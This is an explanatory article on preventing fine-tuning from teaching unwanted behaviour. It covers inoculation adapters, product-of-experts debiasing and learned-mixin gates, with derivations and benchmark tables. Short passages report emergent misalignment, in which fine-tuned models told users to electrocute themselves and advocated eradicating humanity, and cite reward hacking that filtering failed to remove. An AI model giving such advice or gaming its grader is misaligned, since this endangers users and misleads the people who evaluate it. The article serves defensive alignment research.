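# Can a pre-learned side module absorb unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning?

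## The problem and the basic terms

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers do it to add something, such as a language, a house style or a skill. The examples nearly always contain more than the developer meant to teach, and the model learns whatever helps it reproduce them. One remedy is to keep the unwanted behaviour in a separate component that has already learned it. The developer attaches this component during fine-tuning and removes it before anyone uses the model.

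*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example of the problem. The researchers took an existing dataset of questions about extreme sports with dangerous answers, had GPT-4.1 translate the answers into French, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 5,000 of the translated examples. In this example, the developer wants the model to answer in French but not to be reckless. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns both, and the recklessness spreads to questions unrelated to sport.

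Cleaning the data first is probably the right solution where it works. It fails here because every answer is both French and reckless, so deleting the reckless answers deletes all the French. Someone could write new answers. Riché and colleagues did generate a harmless French set, but only for comparison, because they assumed a developer in this position would not have one. On tasks that are hard to oversee, nobody may know which examples are bad. Automatic filters also make mistakes. According to the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English, and models trained on toxicity-filtered text get worse at detecting toxicity. Even a filter that catches every visible case may not be enough. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*,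 cite earlier work on reward hacking (scoring well by gaming the grader) in which filtering out the offending episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed.

### The recipe

The alternative leaves the data as they are and has three steps.

1. Train a side module on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone.
2. Freeze the side module, meaning that its numbers no longer change, attach it, and train the main model on the mixed data with the module in place.
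3. Remove the side module and deploy the main model.

"Main model" here means the trainable part that the developer keeps. It can be a whole network or a small add-on to a network whose weights stay fixed. In the French case, both the main model and the side module are add-ons. Riché and colleagues call the side module an inoculation adapter. They trained theirs on 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, after another model had rewritten the answers to be egregiously misaligned. The side module was therefore not trained on the sports data. It learned harmfulness in general, and they hoped this would cover the particular harmfulness of the sports answers.

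### What training changes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $o_j$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

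The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives an example with three options whose logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

Training requires a measure of how wrong the model is, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option. In the example above, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the second option is correct, and 2.30 if the third is. Fine-tuning on text averages this loss over all the tokens of the example answers.

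The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number in the model, how the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Training repeatedly nudges every number in the direction that lowers the loss. At the logits, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. If the second option is correct, that gives 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. A training step raises the second logit and lowers the other two, in proportion to how far off each was. The model therefore learns little where its error is small. If it had already given the correct option a probability of 0.99, that option's entry would have been −0.01 and the step would have changed almost nothing.

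In the French sports data, the questions are in English, so the original model gives a low probability to a French opening word, which produces a large error. Later, the example answer includes advice to skip the safety check. The original model gives that a low probability too, which produces another large error. During training, each prediction starts from the correct preceding words, so continuing in French is presumably easy once a sentence has begun in French. Much of what the model learns about answering in French must therefore come from the first few tokens, and what it learns about recklessness from later ones. The loss adds these errors together without distinguishing wanted changes from unwanted ones.

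LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the technique that makes it easy to attach and detach a module in a large network. A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix of weights $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the output becomes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

The inner dimension of the product, its rank, is small. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, while an adapter of rank 32, the rank that Riché and colleagues used, needs 256,000 for the same matrix. As *BaLoRA* (2026) sets out the method, $B$ usually starts at zero, so a new adapter contributes nothing until training has moved it. In the French case two adapters sit side by side on one fixed network:

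$$y = Wx + B_{\text{side}}A_{\text{side}}x + B_{\text{main}}A_{\text{main}}x$$

The second step of the recipe changes only $A_{\text{main}}$ and $B_{\text{main}}$. Since $B_{\text{main}}$ starts at zero, the model already shows the unwanted behaviour when this step begins. The third step deletes the middle term.

Much of the older work on this idea concerns shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, a classifier of animal photographs can learn to answer "cow" whenever it sees grass, and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The papers on removing shortcuts call them biases, and they too train a deliberately bad predictor first and then train the real one alongside it. The match with the French case is imperfect, because with a shortcut the training labels are correct and only the model's way of reaching them is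 poor. The labels in the sports data are themselves reckless, so a model that reproduces them perfectly has to be reckless, at least about sport.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that a language model acquires after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity. In a control experiment, Betley's group presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). The code alone therefore does not produce the effect, and the implied reason for writing it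 seems to matter as well.

Insecure code is one of many triggers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that extreme-sports recommendations, along with bad medical and financial advice, are now standard datasets for producing the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects all caused a similar degree of misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for filtering, because the examples a filter is most likely to miss are at least as harmful as the ones it would catch.

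Askin and colleagues tested how far misalignment spreads beyond the fine-tuning data. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance, sport) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique, summary), fine-tuned on bad answers from one combination at a time, and tested on all twelve. The kind of request affected the spread more than the topic did. This suggests that a model fine-tuned on reckless sports advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary of a sports article.

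Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues and colleagues count misbehaviour as emergent only if fine-tuning increased it, it appears outside the training subject, and a loss of ability does not explain it. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored the change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst attainable). Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, but it also lost nearly seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of that score may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The researchers suspect that its unusual architecture limited the adapters' effect, since they touched the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. With only one training run per combination of model and dataset, the exact scores are somewhat uncertain, but the spread is too wide to attribute to noise. Researchers still dispute why narrow data has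 such broad effects.

The absence of unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning with a side module is evidence that the module works only if the behaviour appears after fine-tuning without it.

### Absorption and how to measure it

Absorption means that the main model, after the side module is removed, shows less of the unwanted behaviour than it would have if trained on the same data without the module. This definition covers only how the two trained models behave, not what happened inside them.

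By itself it is also too easy to satisfy. Setting the learning rate to zero, so that the model does not train at all, prevents every bad lesson in the data. So absorption needs two measurements. Suppression is how much of the unwanted behaviour stays out of the main model, and retention is how much of the wanted behaviour the main model still learns. Riché and colleagues anchor both with three reference models: one with no fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on the mixed data with no side module, and one fine-tuned on the clean data that a real developer would lack. Write $U$ for the rate of unwanted behaviour and $D$ for the rate of wanted behaviour. Then

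$$\text{suppression} = \frac{U_{\text{mixed}} - U_{\text{method}}}{U_{\text{mixed}} - U_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{D_{\text{method}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the original model gives harmful answers 0% of the time, the model trained on mixed data 40%, and the model trained with a side module 10%. Suppression is 30/40, or 0.75. Suppose also that the original model never answers an English question in French, the clean-data model does so 90% of the time, and the side-module model 72%. Retention is 72/90, or 0.8. A model like Qwen3.8-27B is useless as a test bed because the denominator in its suppression formula is close to zero.

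In the French case, $U$ comes from ten answers to each of 48 questions unrelated to the training data. A second language model grades every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for harmfulness. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 70 for harmfulness and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes garbled text.

Riché and colleagues clip both scores to the range from 0 to 1 when they average over several experiments, so a method gets the same score whether it has no effect or makes the unwanted behaviour worse than ordinary fine-tuning does. They do this because a developer could always leave the method out. That reason is fair but incomplete, because the developer would have to train and test the comparison model to find out that the method had made the behaviour worse.

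French is also a deliberate choice of wanted behaviour. In many experiments on emergent misalignment, the goal is to keep the narrow lesson (such as bad medical advice) and prevent it from spreading to other subjects. A method that simply stops a model from generalising would do very well on such a test but poorly here, because the developer wants the French to carry over to every subject and the harmfulness to carry over to none.

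### Frozen and trainable modules

A frozen module removes the error that the main model would otherwise have learned from. The module's own weights do not change while the main model trains. The word "absorption" is therefore misleading for a frozen module, since it suggests that the module takes something in.

In the sports data example, with invented probabilities, the original model assigns 0.05 to the target token at the point where an answer turns reckless, so the gradient entry for that token is −0.95. With the side module attached, the combined model assigns it 0.90, and the entry shrinks to −0.10. The side module doesn't change the probability of the French opening word, which stays at 0.02, so its entry stays at −0.98. The main model therefore receives nearly the full training signal for French but only about a tenth of the signal for recklessness.

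In most of their experiments, Riché and colleagues found a lower loss at the start of training with the side module attached, as this account predicts. This is modest support, because one can't tell from the total loss which tokens had lower loss. The older work on classifiers mostly used a product of experts, which adds the logits of two predictors, so the reasoning about errors applies directly. Adapters add their contributions inside the network, many layers before the logits are computed, so the same reasoning holds at best approximately.

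A trainable side module can work differently because its own weights change while the main model trains. It can learn the unwanted behaviour from the mixed data, and removing the module then removes what it learned. But in ordinary training the module and the main model receive the same error, so nothing makes the module learn the recklessness and the main model learn the French. Separating the two requires a way to direct the updates. Gradient routing does this by masking gradients so that chosen examples change only a chosen region of the network.

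To use a frozen module, the developer needs examples of the unwanted behaviour by itself, from any source, before the main training begins. A few thousand rewritten chat conversations were enough to build this module. With a trainable module, the developer instead needs a way to tell from the training data which updates should go to the module and which to the main model. Labelling whole examples would not be enough for the French sports data, because every answer shows both behaviours.

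## How a frozen predictor removes the learning signal

Three research groups published nearly the same method in 2019, all for classifiers with a known shortcut. They tested it mainly on natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to repeat the premise with a "not" added. A classifier can therefore often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, measured 61.8% accuracy for such a classifier on the standard SNLI dataset, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.2%.

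A classifier that sees only the hypothesis makes a good side module because it can learn the shortcut and little else. It is called a bias-only model in the debiasing papers.

### The product of experts

Let $b$ be the side module's probabilities for the classes and $p$ the main model's. During training, the loss uses neither of them directly. It uses the combination

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

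which multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, call this the bias product. It comes from Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 work on products of experts. Clark's group and He's group both train $b$ first and then freeze it. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both predictors at once, but they stop the module's own loss from changing any layers that the two share. After training, all three groups throw $b$ away and use $p$ alone.

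### The gradient

Write $m_j$ for the main model's logits. Since $\log p_j$ differs from $m_j$ only by a constant, and softmax ignores constants,

$$\hat p_j = \frac{b_j e^{m_j}}{\sum_k b_k e^{m_k}}$$

If the correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log \hat p_y = -m_y - \log b_y + \log \sum_k b_k e^{m_k}$$

Now differentiate with respect to $m_j$. The first term gives −1 if $j$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second gives nothing, because $b$ is frozen. The third gives $\hat p_j$. So

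$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_j} = \hat p_j - [j = y]$$

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. This is the same rule as in ordinary training, prediction minus target, except that the prediction is now the combined one. If the module already puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the error is close to zero, even if the main model by itself has no idea of the answer.

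Take three classes and a main model that has learned nothing yet, so that it gives each class a third. The correct class comes first in each list:

| Case | Module's probabilities | Loss | Gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | – | 1.10 | −0.67, +0.33, +0.33 |
| Module right | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.105 | −0.10, +0.05, +0.05 |
| Module wrong | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95, +0.90, +0.05 |

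An example the module gets wrong produces a gradient on the correct logit 9.5 times as large as an example it gets right. If the module is right on 90% of the examples, the remaining 10% supply about half the total gradient, compared with a tenth in ordinary training.

Examples that contain the shortcut still update the main model, but a few large pushes away from the shortcut cancel the many small pushes towards it. Suppose that hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions 90% of the time, with 5% for each other label, and that the module's probabilities match these frequencies. In nine cases out of ten, training pushes the contradiction logit up by 0.10, and in the tenth it pushes the logit down by 0.90. The average is zero, so training doesn't teach the main model to connect "not" with contradiction. Without the module, the average would be an upward push of 0.57. The pushes cancel exactly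 only if the module's confidence is right, and the main model learns from any remainder.

Mahabadi and colleagues note that a module that gives every class the same probability leaves the ordinary gradient unchanged. The gradient approaches zero only as the module's probability for the correct class approaches 1, so their statement that it is zero when the module classifies the example correctly is a little too strong. In the table's setting, a module that gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 still leaves a gradient of −0.40.

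The module also affects when the main model stops learning. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) analyses the case of two classes, where each predictor has a single logit, $m$ for the main model and $w$ for the module. For a positive example, the gradient on $m$ is $\sigma(m+w) - 1$, where $\sigma$ is the two-class version of softmax. A main model with $m = 5$ gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, and without the module its gradient would be −0.007. If the module strongly favours the wrong answer, with $w = -5$, the gradient is −0.5 and the main model keeps learning. With $w = 5$, the gradient is only −0.007 even when the main model gives both classes equal probability ($m = 0$).

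The method depends on the module's confident mistakes being the cases where the shortcut fails. Sanh and colleagues checked this for a small language model fine-tuned on MNLI, another inference dataset, without specifying the shortcuts. They sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that the model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, the hypothesis contained a negation and the model predicted contradiction, and in another 43%, the two sentences shared many words and the model predicted entailment. Earlier researchers had found both shortcuts by other means. *MAVias* (2024) makes the same gradient argument for image classifiers, assuming that the module is much more confident about the correct class when the shortcut points to it.

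### The probabilistic justification

The gradient shows what happens during training but not what the main model ends up computing. Clark and colleagues give an argument for that. Split the input $x$ into the shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and let $c$ be the label. The aim is to write the probability of the label given the whole input as a product of two predictors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
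p(c \mid x) &= p(c \mid x^b, x^{-b}) \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c, x^{-b}) \\
&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c) \\
&= p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)\, p(x^b)}{p(c)} \\
&\propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line restates the split. The second applies Bayes' rule while holding $x^{-b}$ fixed, and drops a factor that is the same for every label. The third line uses the only real assumption, that the shortcut features and the remaining features are independent given the label. For the "not" shortcut, this means that among contradictions, the presence of "not" is independent of the rest of the sentence pair. The fourth line applies Bayes' rule again to turn the probability of the shortcut given the label into the probability of the label given the shortcut, which a bias-only model estimates. The last line drops $p(x^b)$, which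 is also the same for every label.

This leaves a predictor that uses everything except the shortcut, multiplied by the bias-only model and divided by the frequency of each label. There is usually no way to remove the shortcut from the input, so the first factor can't be trained directly. The main model $p$ sees the full input. But if the bias-only model $b$ is fixed and the product has to match $p(c \mid x)$, only one $p$ is possible, and under the independence assumption it is the one that doesn't use the shortcut.

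Clark and colleagues leave out the division by $p(c)$ in practice. On MNLI the three labels are equally common, so the factor makes no difference. Their question-answering models pick out a position in a passage, and the module can't easily learn a preference among positions. In visual question answering they wanted to remove the model's preference for common answers anyway. When some labels are more common than others, leaving out the factor makes the main model learn $p(c \mid x^{-b})/p(c)$, so it underrates common labels once the module is removed.

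Clark and colleagues say the independence assumption will often be too strong. If something else in the input indicates when the shortcut is unreliable, the main model can learn to offset the module's errors, and those offsets remain after the module is removed. Their learned-mixin method adds a trained gate to address this. The derivation also assumes that the module receives only the shortcut. The small language model of Sanh and colleagues and the side adapter in the French sports case both receive the whole input, so only the gradient argument applies to them.

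### Fitting the residual

He et al. describe the same training procedure as fitting the residual. In statistics, a residual is what is left of the data after subtracting a model's prediction, and a second model can be fitted to it. Here the subtraction happens in the logits. The module's logits and the main model's sum to the best combined predictor, so the main model learns whatever has to be added to the module's logits to get the right answer.

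They also rewrite the loss in a way that makes the effect easier to see:

$$L = -\log p_y + \log \sum_k b_k p_k - \log b_y$$

The first term is the main model's ordinary loss, the middle term is a penalty that grows as the main model's predictions come to resemble the module's, and the last term is a constant. In the three-class example, if the module is right and the main model copies its probabilities exactly, the ordinary loss falls by 0.99 but the penalty rises by 0.89, so the total loss falls by only 0.10. When the module is wrong, copying raises the total loss from 3.00 to 5.79. If the module is right 90% of the time, copying raises the average total loss from 0.39 to 0.58.

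The full gradient on the correct logit is $\hat p_y - 1$, which is never positive, so no example trains the main model to lower the logit of the correct label. If the main model has already learned the shortcut, only examples where the shortcut fails can correct it. He et al. say that the method "unlearns" the bias through negative gradient updates on examples the module predicts well, but this is true only of the penalty term by itself.

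### Reweighting the examples instead

A simpler use of the side module is to let it decide how much each example counts. Clark and colleagues used this as a baseline, giving each example the weight $1 - b_y$. The main model then trains alone on the weighted data, and the gradient becomes

$$(1 - b_y)(p_j - [j = y])$$

Product-of-experts training closely resembles reweighting at the start of training, and people often treat the two methods as one. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for instance, describes product-of-experts training as dynamically downweighting examples. In the three-class example, reweighting gives a gradient on the correct logit of −0.07 when the module is right and −0.63 when it is wrong, again a ratio of 9.5. The methods differ in their effect on the other two logits. When the module is wrong, reweighting pushes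 both incorrect classes down by the same amount (0.32), whereas the product pushes the class the module favoured down by 0.90 and barely changes the other.

Clark and colleagues built a dataset on which reweighting helps much less than the product. They added a token to each MNLI hypothesis that named one of the three labels and was correct only 3% of the time, so it nearly always ruled one label out. A module that reads the token gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example. Reweighting therefore gives almost every example the same weight, about 0.5, which barely changes training. The product still works because the module gives the excluded label a probability of only 0.03, so the main model only has to learn to choose between the other two. On test data with random tokens, ordinary training reached 68.1% accuracy, reweighting 70.4% and the product 77.3%. Training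 on data without the shortcut gave 78.9%.

The advantage mostly disappears on natural shortcuts. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) tested both methods with the same kind of module, a copy of the main model trained on a small sample. On HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading, reweighting scored 68.6% and the product 68.5%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. On a fact-checking test, they scored 65.6% and 65.3%, compared with 63.1% for ordinary training.

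Deleting every example that the module gets right is a cruder version of reweighting, and it lowers accuracy much more. He et al. tested this with a hypothesis-only module and BERT, a widely used language model of the time. On ordinary SNLI test data, BERT scored 71.2% after deletion, 89.8% with the product and 90.8% with ordinary training.

Reweighting also loses its effect over repeated passes through the data in networks trained without regularisation, as *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation for models that can separate the training classes perfectly. The intuition comes from linear classifiers, where long training converges on the separating boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. That boundary depends on the positions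 of the examples, not on their weights.

Adding a term to the logits works better than reweighting, at least for a while. In *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added the logarithm of how often each label occurs together with the shortcut feature. For any given input, this is the same as a product of experts whose module sees only that feature. They tested it on small images in which the type of visual corruption usually indicated the class. When they trained only the last layer of a network, accuracy averaged over all combinations of class and corruption was 20.8% with ordinary training, 23.8% with reweighting and 30.2% with the added term. When they trained a whole network and supplied the true groups, the figures were 39.5%, 42.1% and 54.3%.

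Kini (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proved that for linear classifiers, additive adjustments also stop working if training continues long after the model fits every example. This makes sense because the module adds a fixed amount, while the main model's logits can keep growing until that amount no longer matters. Fine-tuning a language model usually stops well before then. For example, Riché and colleagues made a single pass over their data.

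### What goes missing with the shortcut

The gradient on the logits reaches the main model's weights by the chain rule. For a weight $\theta$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_j (\hat p_j - [j = y]) \frac{\partial m_j}{\partial \theta}$$

If the brackets are close to zero, no weight moves much, so the module reduces what the main model learns from the whole example, including the parts unrelated to the shortcut. For instance, a contradiction that contains "not" may also be a good example of how two sentences conflict, but the main model learns little about that either.

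Clark and colleagues, who helped develop the method, note that it effectively reduces the amount of training data, and say that an ideal method would make the main model solve the same examples by other means. *Guide the Learner* (2023) adds that a correct prediction by the module doesn't prove that the example is biased, because the main model might have reached the same answer legitimately.

The main model loses more of its learning signal when the module is good at the actual task. He et al. tried a module that saw all the words of both sentences but not their order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI, and much of that accuracy presumably came from the sentences' actual meaning. With this module, BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90.8% to 84.7%, and the accuracy of a simpler main model, which also ignored word order, fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. Some of this drop is intended, since the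 shortcut works on ordinary test data and the main model no longer uses it. But the simpler model could learn little that the module had not already learned, so it had hardly any residual to fit.

Utama and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost signal by gradually weakening the module. They raised its probabilities to a power that fell from 1 during training, then rescaled them to sum to 1. At a power of 0.5, a module's 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16, and the gradient on the correct logit in the three-class example grows from −0.10 to −0.32. Weakening the module also lets the main model learn more of the shortcut. On HANS, the product's score fell from 68.5% to 66.8%.

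### One prediction per token

A classifier makes one prediction per example, so the module either predicts the label or doesn't. In a language model, the formula applies to each token separately, so the module removes the signal only from the tokens it predicts.

In *N-gram Is Back*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) trained language models this way, though not to remove anything unwanted. Their module was a 5-gram model, which predicts the next word from the previous four using counts of word sequences in the training text. They froze it and added its log-probabilities, multiplied by a constant, to a neural network's logits. The loss is small where the 5-gram model already predicts the next word well, so the network can learn mainly from words that depend on text more than four words back.

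Li and colleagues measured the results in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the 5-gram model alone scored 116.4, a GPT-2 network trained alone scored 22.2, and the two together, with their logits added, scored 21.3. Averaging their probabilities instead gave 60.2. The network evidently learned something that complemented the 5-gram model. But the 5-gram model stayed in place at test time, so these scores don't show how well the network would predict short phrases without it.

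In the French sports data, a module that has learned only harmfulness therefore leaves most of the signal for French in place. It still removes some of that signal, because the main model learns both French and recklessness from some tokens. If the module correctly predicts the French word for "ignore" in advice to ignore a safety rule, the main model learns less about both recklessness and French from that word.

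## Learned-mixin and the dataset-bias experiments

The product of experts assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues built a dataset to break this assumption. They added two tokens to every MNLI hypothesis, one at the start and one at the end. In 80% of the training examples, the first token names the correct label with 90% probability and the last token is "0". In the other 20%, the first token is random and the last is "1". The main model receives both tokens and can use the last one to detect when the shortcut is unreliable, but the side module receives only the first.

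In the test data the first token is always random, so a main model that ignores it should give the label that token indicates an average probability of 33%. After training with the product, the main model gave that label only 22.5% when the last token was "1", because it had learned to treat the first token as evidence against the label it indicated.

A rough calculation shows why. Over the whole training set the first token is right about 79% of the time, so a well-fitted module gives the label it names a probability of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. If the sentences carried no information, each label would be equally likely when the last token is "1", and the product of the two models' probabilities would be equal across labels only if the main model gave the named label 0.06 and the others 0.47 each. The real main model was less extreme, presumably because the sentences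 carried a good deal of information about the label, but it still had an offset, which remains after the developer removes the module.

When the last token is "0", the problem is reversed. The first token is right 90% of the time, but the module gives it only 0.79, so the main model makes up the difference by learning some of the shortcut. Consistent with this, the main model scored 85.0% on test data with the shortcut intact, while a model trained without the shortcut scored 78.9%.

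### The gate

Learned-mixin adds a trained gate, $g$, that scales the module's contribution separately for each input:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(\log p + g \log b), \qquad g = \text{softplus}(w \cdot h) = \log(1 + e^{w \cdot h})$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations in the main model's last hidden layer, from which it computes its logits, and $w$ is a vector that trains along with the main model. Softplus is never negative, so the gate can't reverse the module's ranking of the classes. A gate of 1 gives the plain product and a gate of 0 gives ordinary training.

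With $m_k$ for the main model's logits and $y$ for the correct class, the loss is

$$L = -m_y - g \log b_y + \log \sum_k b_k^{\,g}\, e^{m_k}$$

The gradient on the main model's logits is still the combined prediction minus the target. The gradient on the gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \sum_k \hat p_k \log b_k - \log b_y$$

The sum is the average of the module's log-probabilities, weighted by the combined prediction. If the module gives the correct class a higher log-probability than this average, the gradient is negative, so training opens the gate further. Otherwise training closes it.

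If a module assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the gate is 1 and the main model has learned nothing, the gradient on the gate is −0.29 when the module is right and +2.60 when it is wrong. If the module is right 90% of the time, these gradients cancel on average and the gate stays at 1. If the module is right less often on a recognisable kind of input, the gate closes for that kind.

This happened in the two-token test, where the gate averaged 0.00 when the first token was random and 1.91 when it was informative. The main model gave the named label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%. A gate above 1 makes sense here because the module is underconfident when the shortcut is reliable. By the same rough calculation as before, a gate of about 1.45 would raise the module's probability from 0.79 to 0.90. Accuracy with random first tokens was 63.2% for ordinary training,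 71.9% for the product and 75.8% for learned-mixin.

### Gate collapse and the entropy penalty

Learned-mixin lets the main model bypass the module. For any trained main model and gate, adding $g \log b_k$ to each of the main model's logits and then setting the gate to 0 leaves the combined prediction and the loss unchanged. The main model receives the whole input, so in principle it can compute whatever the module computes. The training loss is therefore the same whether the main model leaves the shortcut to the module or learns the shortcut itself and switches the module off.

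Training can easily drift towards the second outcome. Suppose the main model in the three-class example has already learned the shortcut and also gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The gradient on a gate of 1 now averages +0.27, so the gate starts to close. Once nearly closed, it reopens slowly, because the chain rule through softplus gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (1 - e^{-g})\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\, h$$

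and the factor in brackets is only 0.12 at a gate of 0.13.

That was the average gate on Adversarial SQuAD. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset in which the model picks the answer out of a passage, and the adversarial version adds a distractor sentence that closely resembles the question. Clark and colleagues used a side module that scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. With a gate of 0.13, a module's 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 shrink to 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, so the main model trains almost as if it were alone. Its score was 42.25, compared with 42.54 for ordinary training. (These are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.)

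Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H(\text{softmax}(g \log b)), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely, so the penalty falls as the gate opens and the module's contribution becomes more decisive. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dH}{dg} = -g\, \text{Var}(\log b)$$

where the variance is taken over the module's scaled probabilities. The penalty therefore always pushes the gate open, unless the gate is exactly 0 or the module has no preference. The correct label doesn't appear in it, so the push is the same whether the module is right or wrong.

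With the penalty, the average gate on Adversarial SQuAD rose from 0.13 to 5.16, and the model's score rose to 51.84. Clark and colleagues attribute the very high gate to a weak module, which gives every token in a sentence the same score. A gate of 5.16 sharpens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to 0.69, 0.16 and 0.16.

The penalty also lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD questions from 80.61 to 75.94, while the plain product lowered it only to 78.63. Part of any such loss is intended, but the algebra suggests another cause. Opening the gate too far and subtracting the same amount from the main model's logits also leaves the prediction loss unchanged, and the penalty favours this. A main model trained this way would be biased against the shortcut after the module is removed, as it was with the plain product in the two-token test.

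### The five tasks

Clark and colleagues used the same two-stage training on all five tasks and tested the main model alone on data where the shortcut fails.

VQA-CP is a benchmark for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Its builders rearranged an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. In HANS, every hypothesis contains only words from the premise, even when the premise does not entail it. For example, "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced". Clark's group made TriviaQA-CP by removing all questions about places from the training data of a trivia dataset and testing on those questions, and they made a second version in the same way with questions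 about people.

| Test | What the side module uses | Main model alone | Reweighting | Product | Learned-mixin | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token MNLI | First token | 63.23 | 69.81 | 71.85 | 75.75 | 75.79 |
| VQA-CP | Question type | 39.18 | 40.06 | 39.93 | 48.69 | 52.05 |
| HANS, with BERT | Word overlap | 62.40 | 69.19 | 67.92 | 64.00 | 66.15 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Word overlap per sentence | 42.54 | 41.55 | 47.17 | 42.25 | 51.84 |
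| TriviaQA-CP, places | Kind of named entity | 41.23 | 40.14 | 44.42 | 41.15 | 47.77 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | Kind of named entity | 39.69 | 39.96 | 40.58 | 41.31 | 44.37 |

The product improved every score, though by less than a point on VQA-CP and on the questions about people. Learned-mixin without the penalty made a large difference only on the two-token data and VQA-CP. On the questions about places, the gate fell to an average of 0.25, and the score didn't improve.

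On VQA-CP the gate seems to have worked as intended. Its value had a correlation of 0.77 with the module's expected accuracy on each question. The gate was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the module's usual answer of "no" was correct. It was 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which is phrased like a yes-or-no question but needs a different answer.

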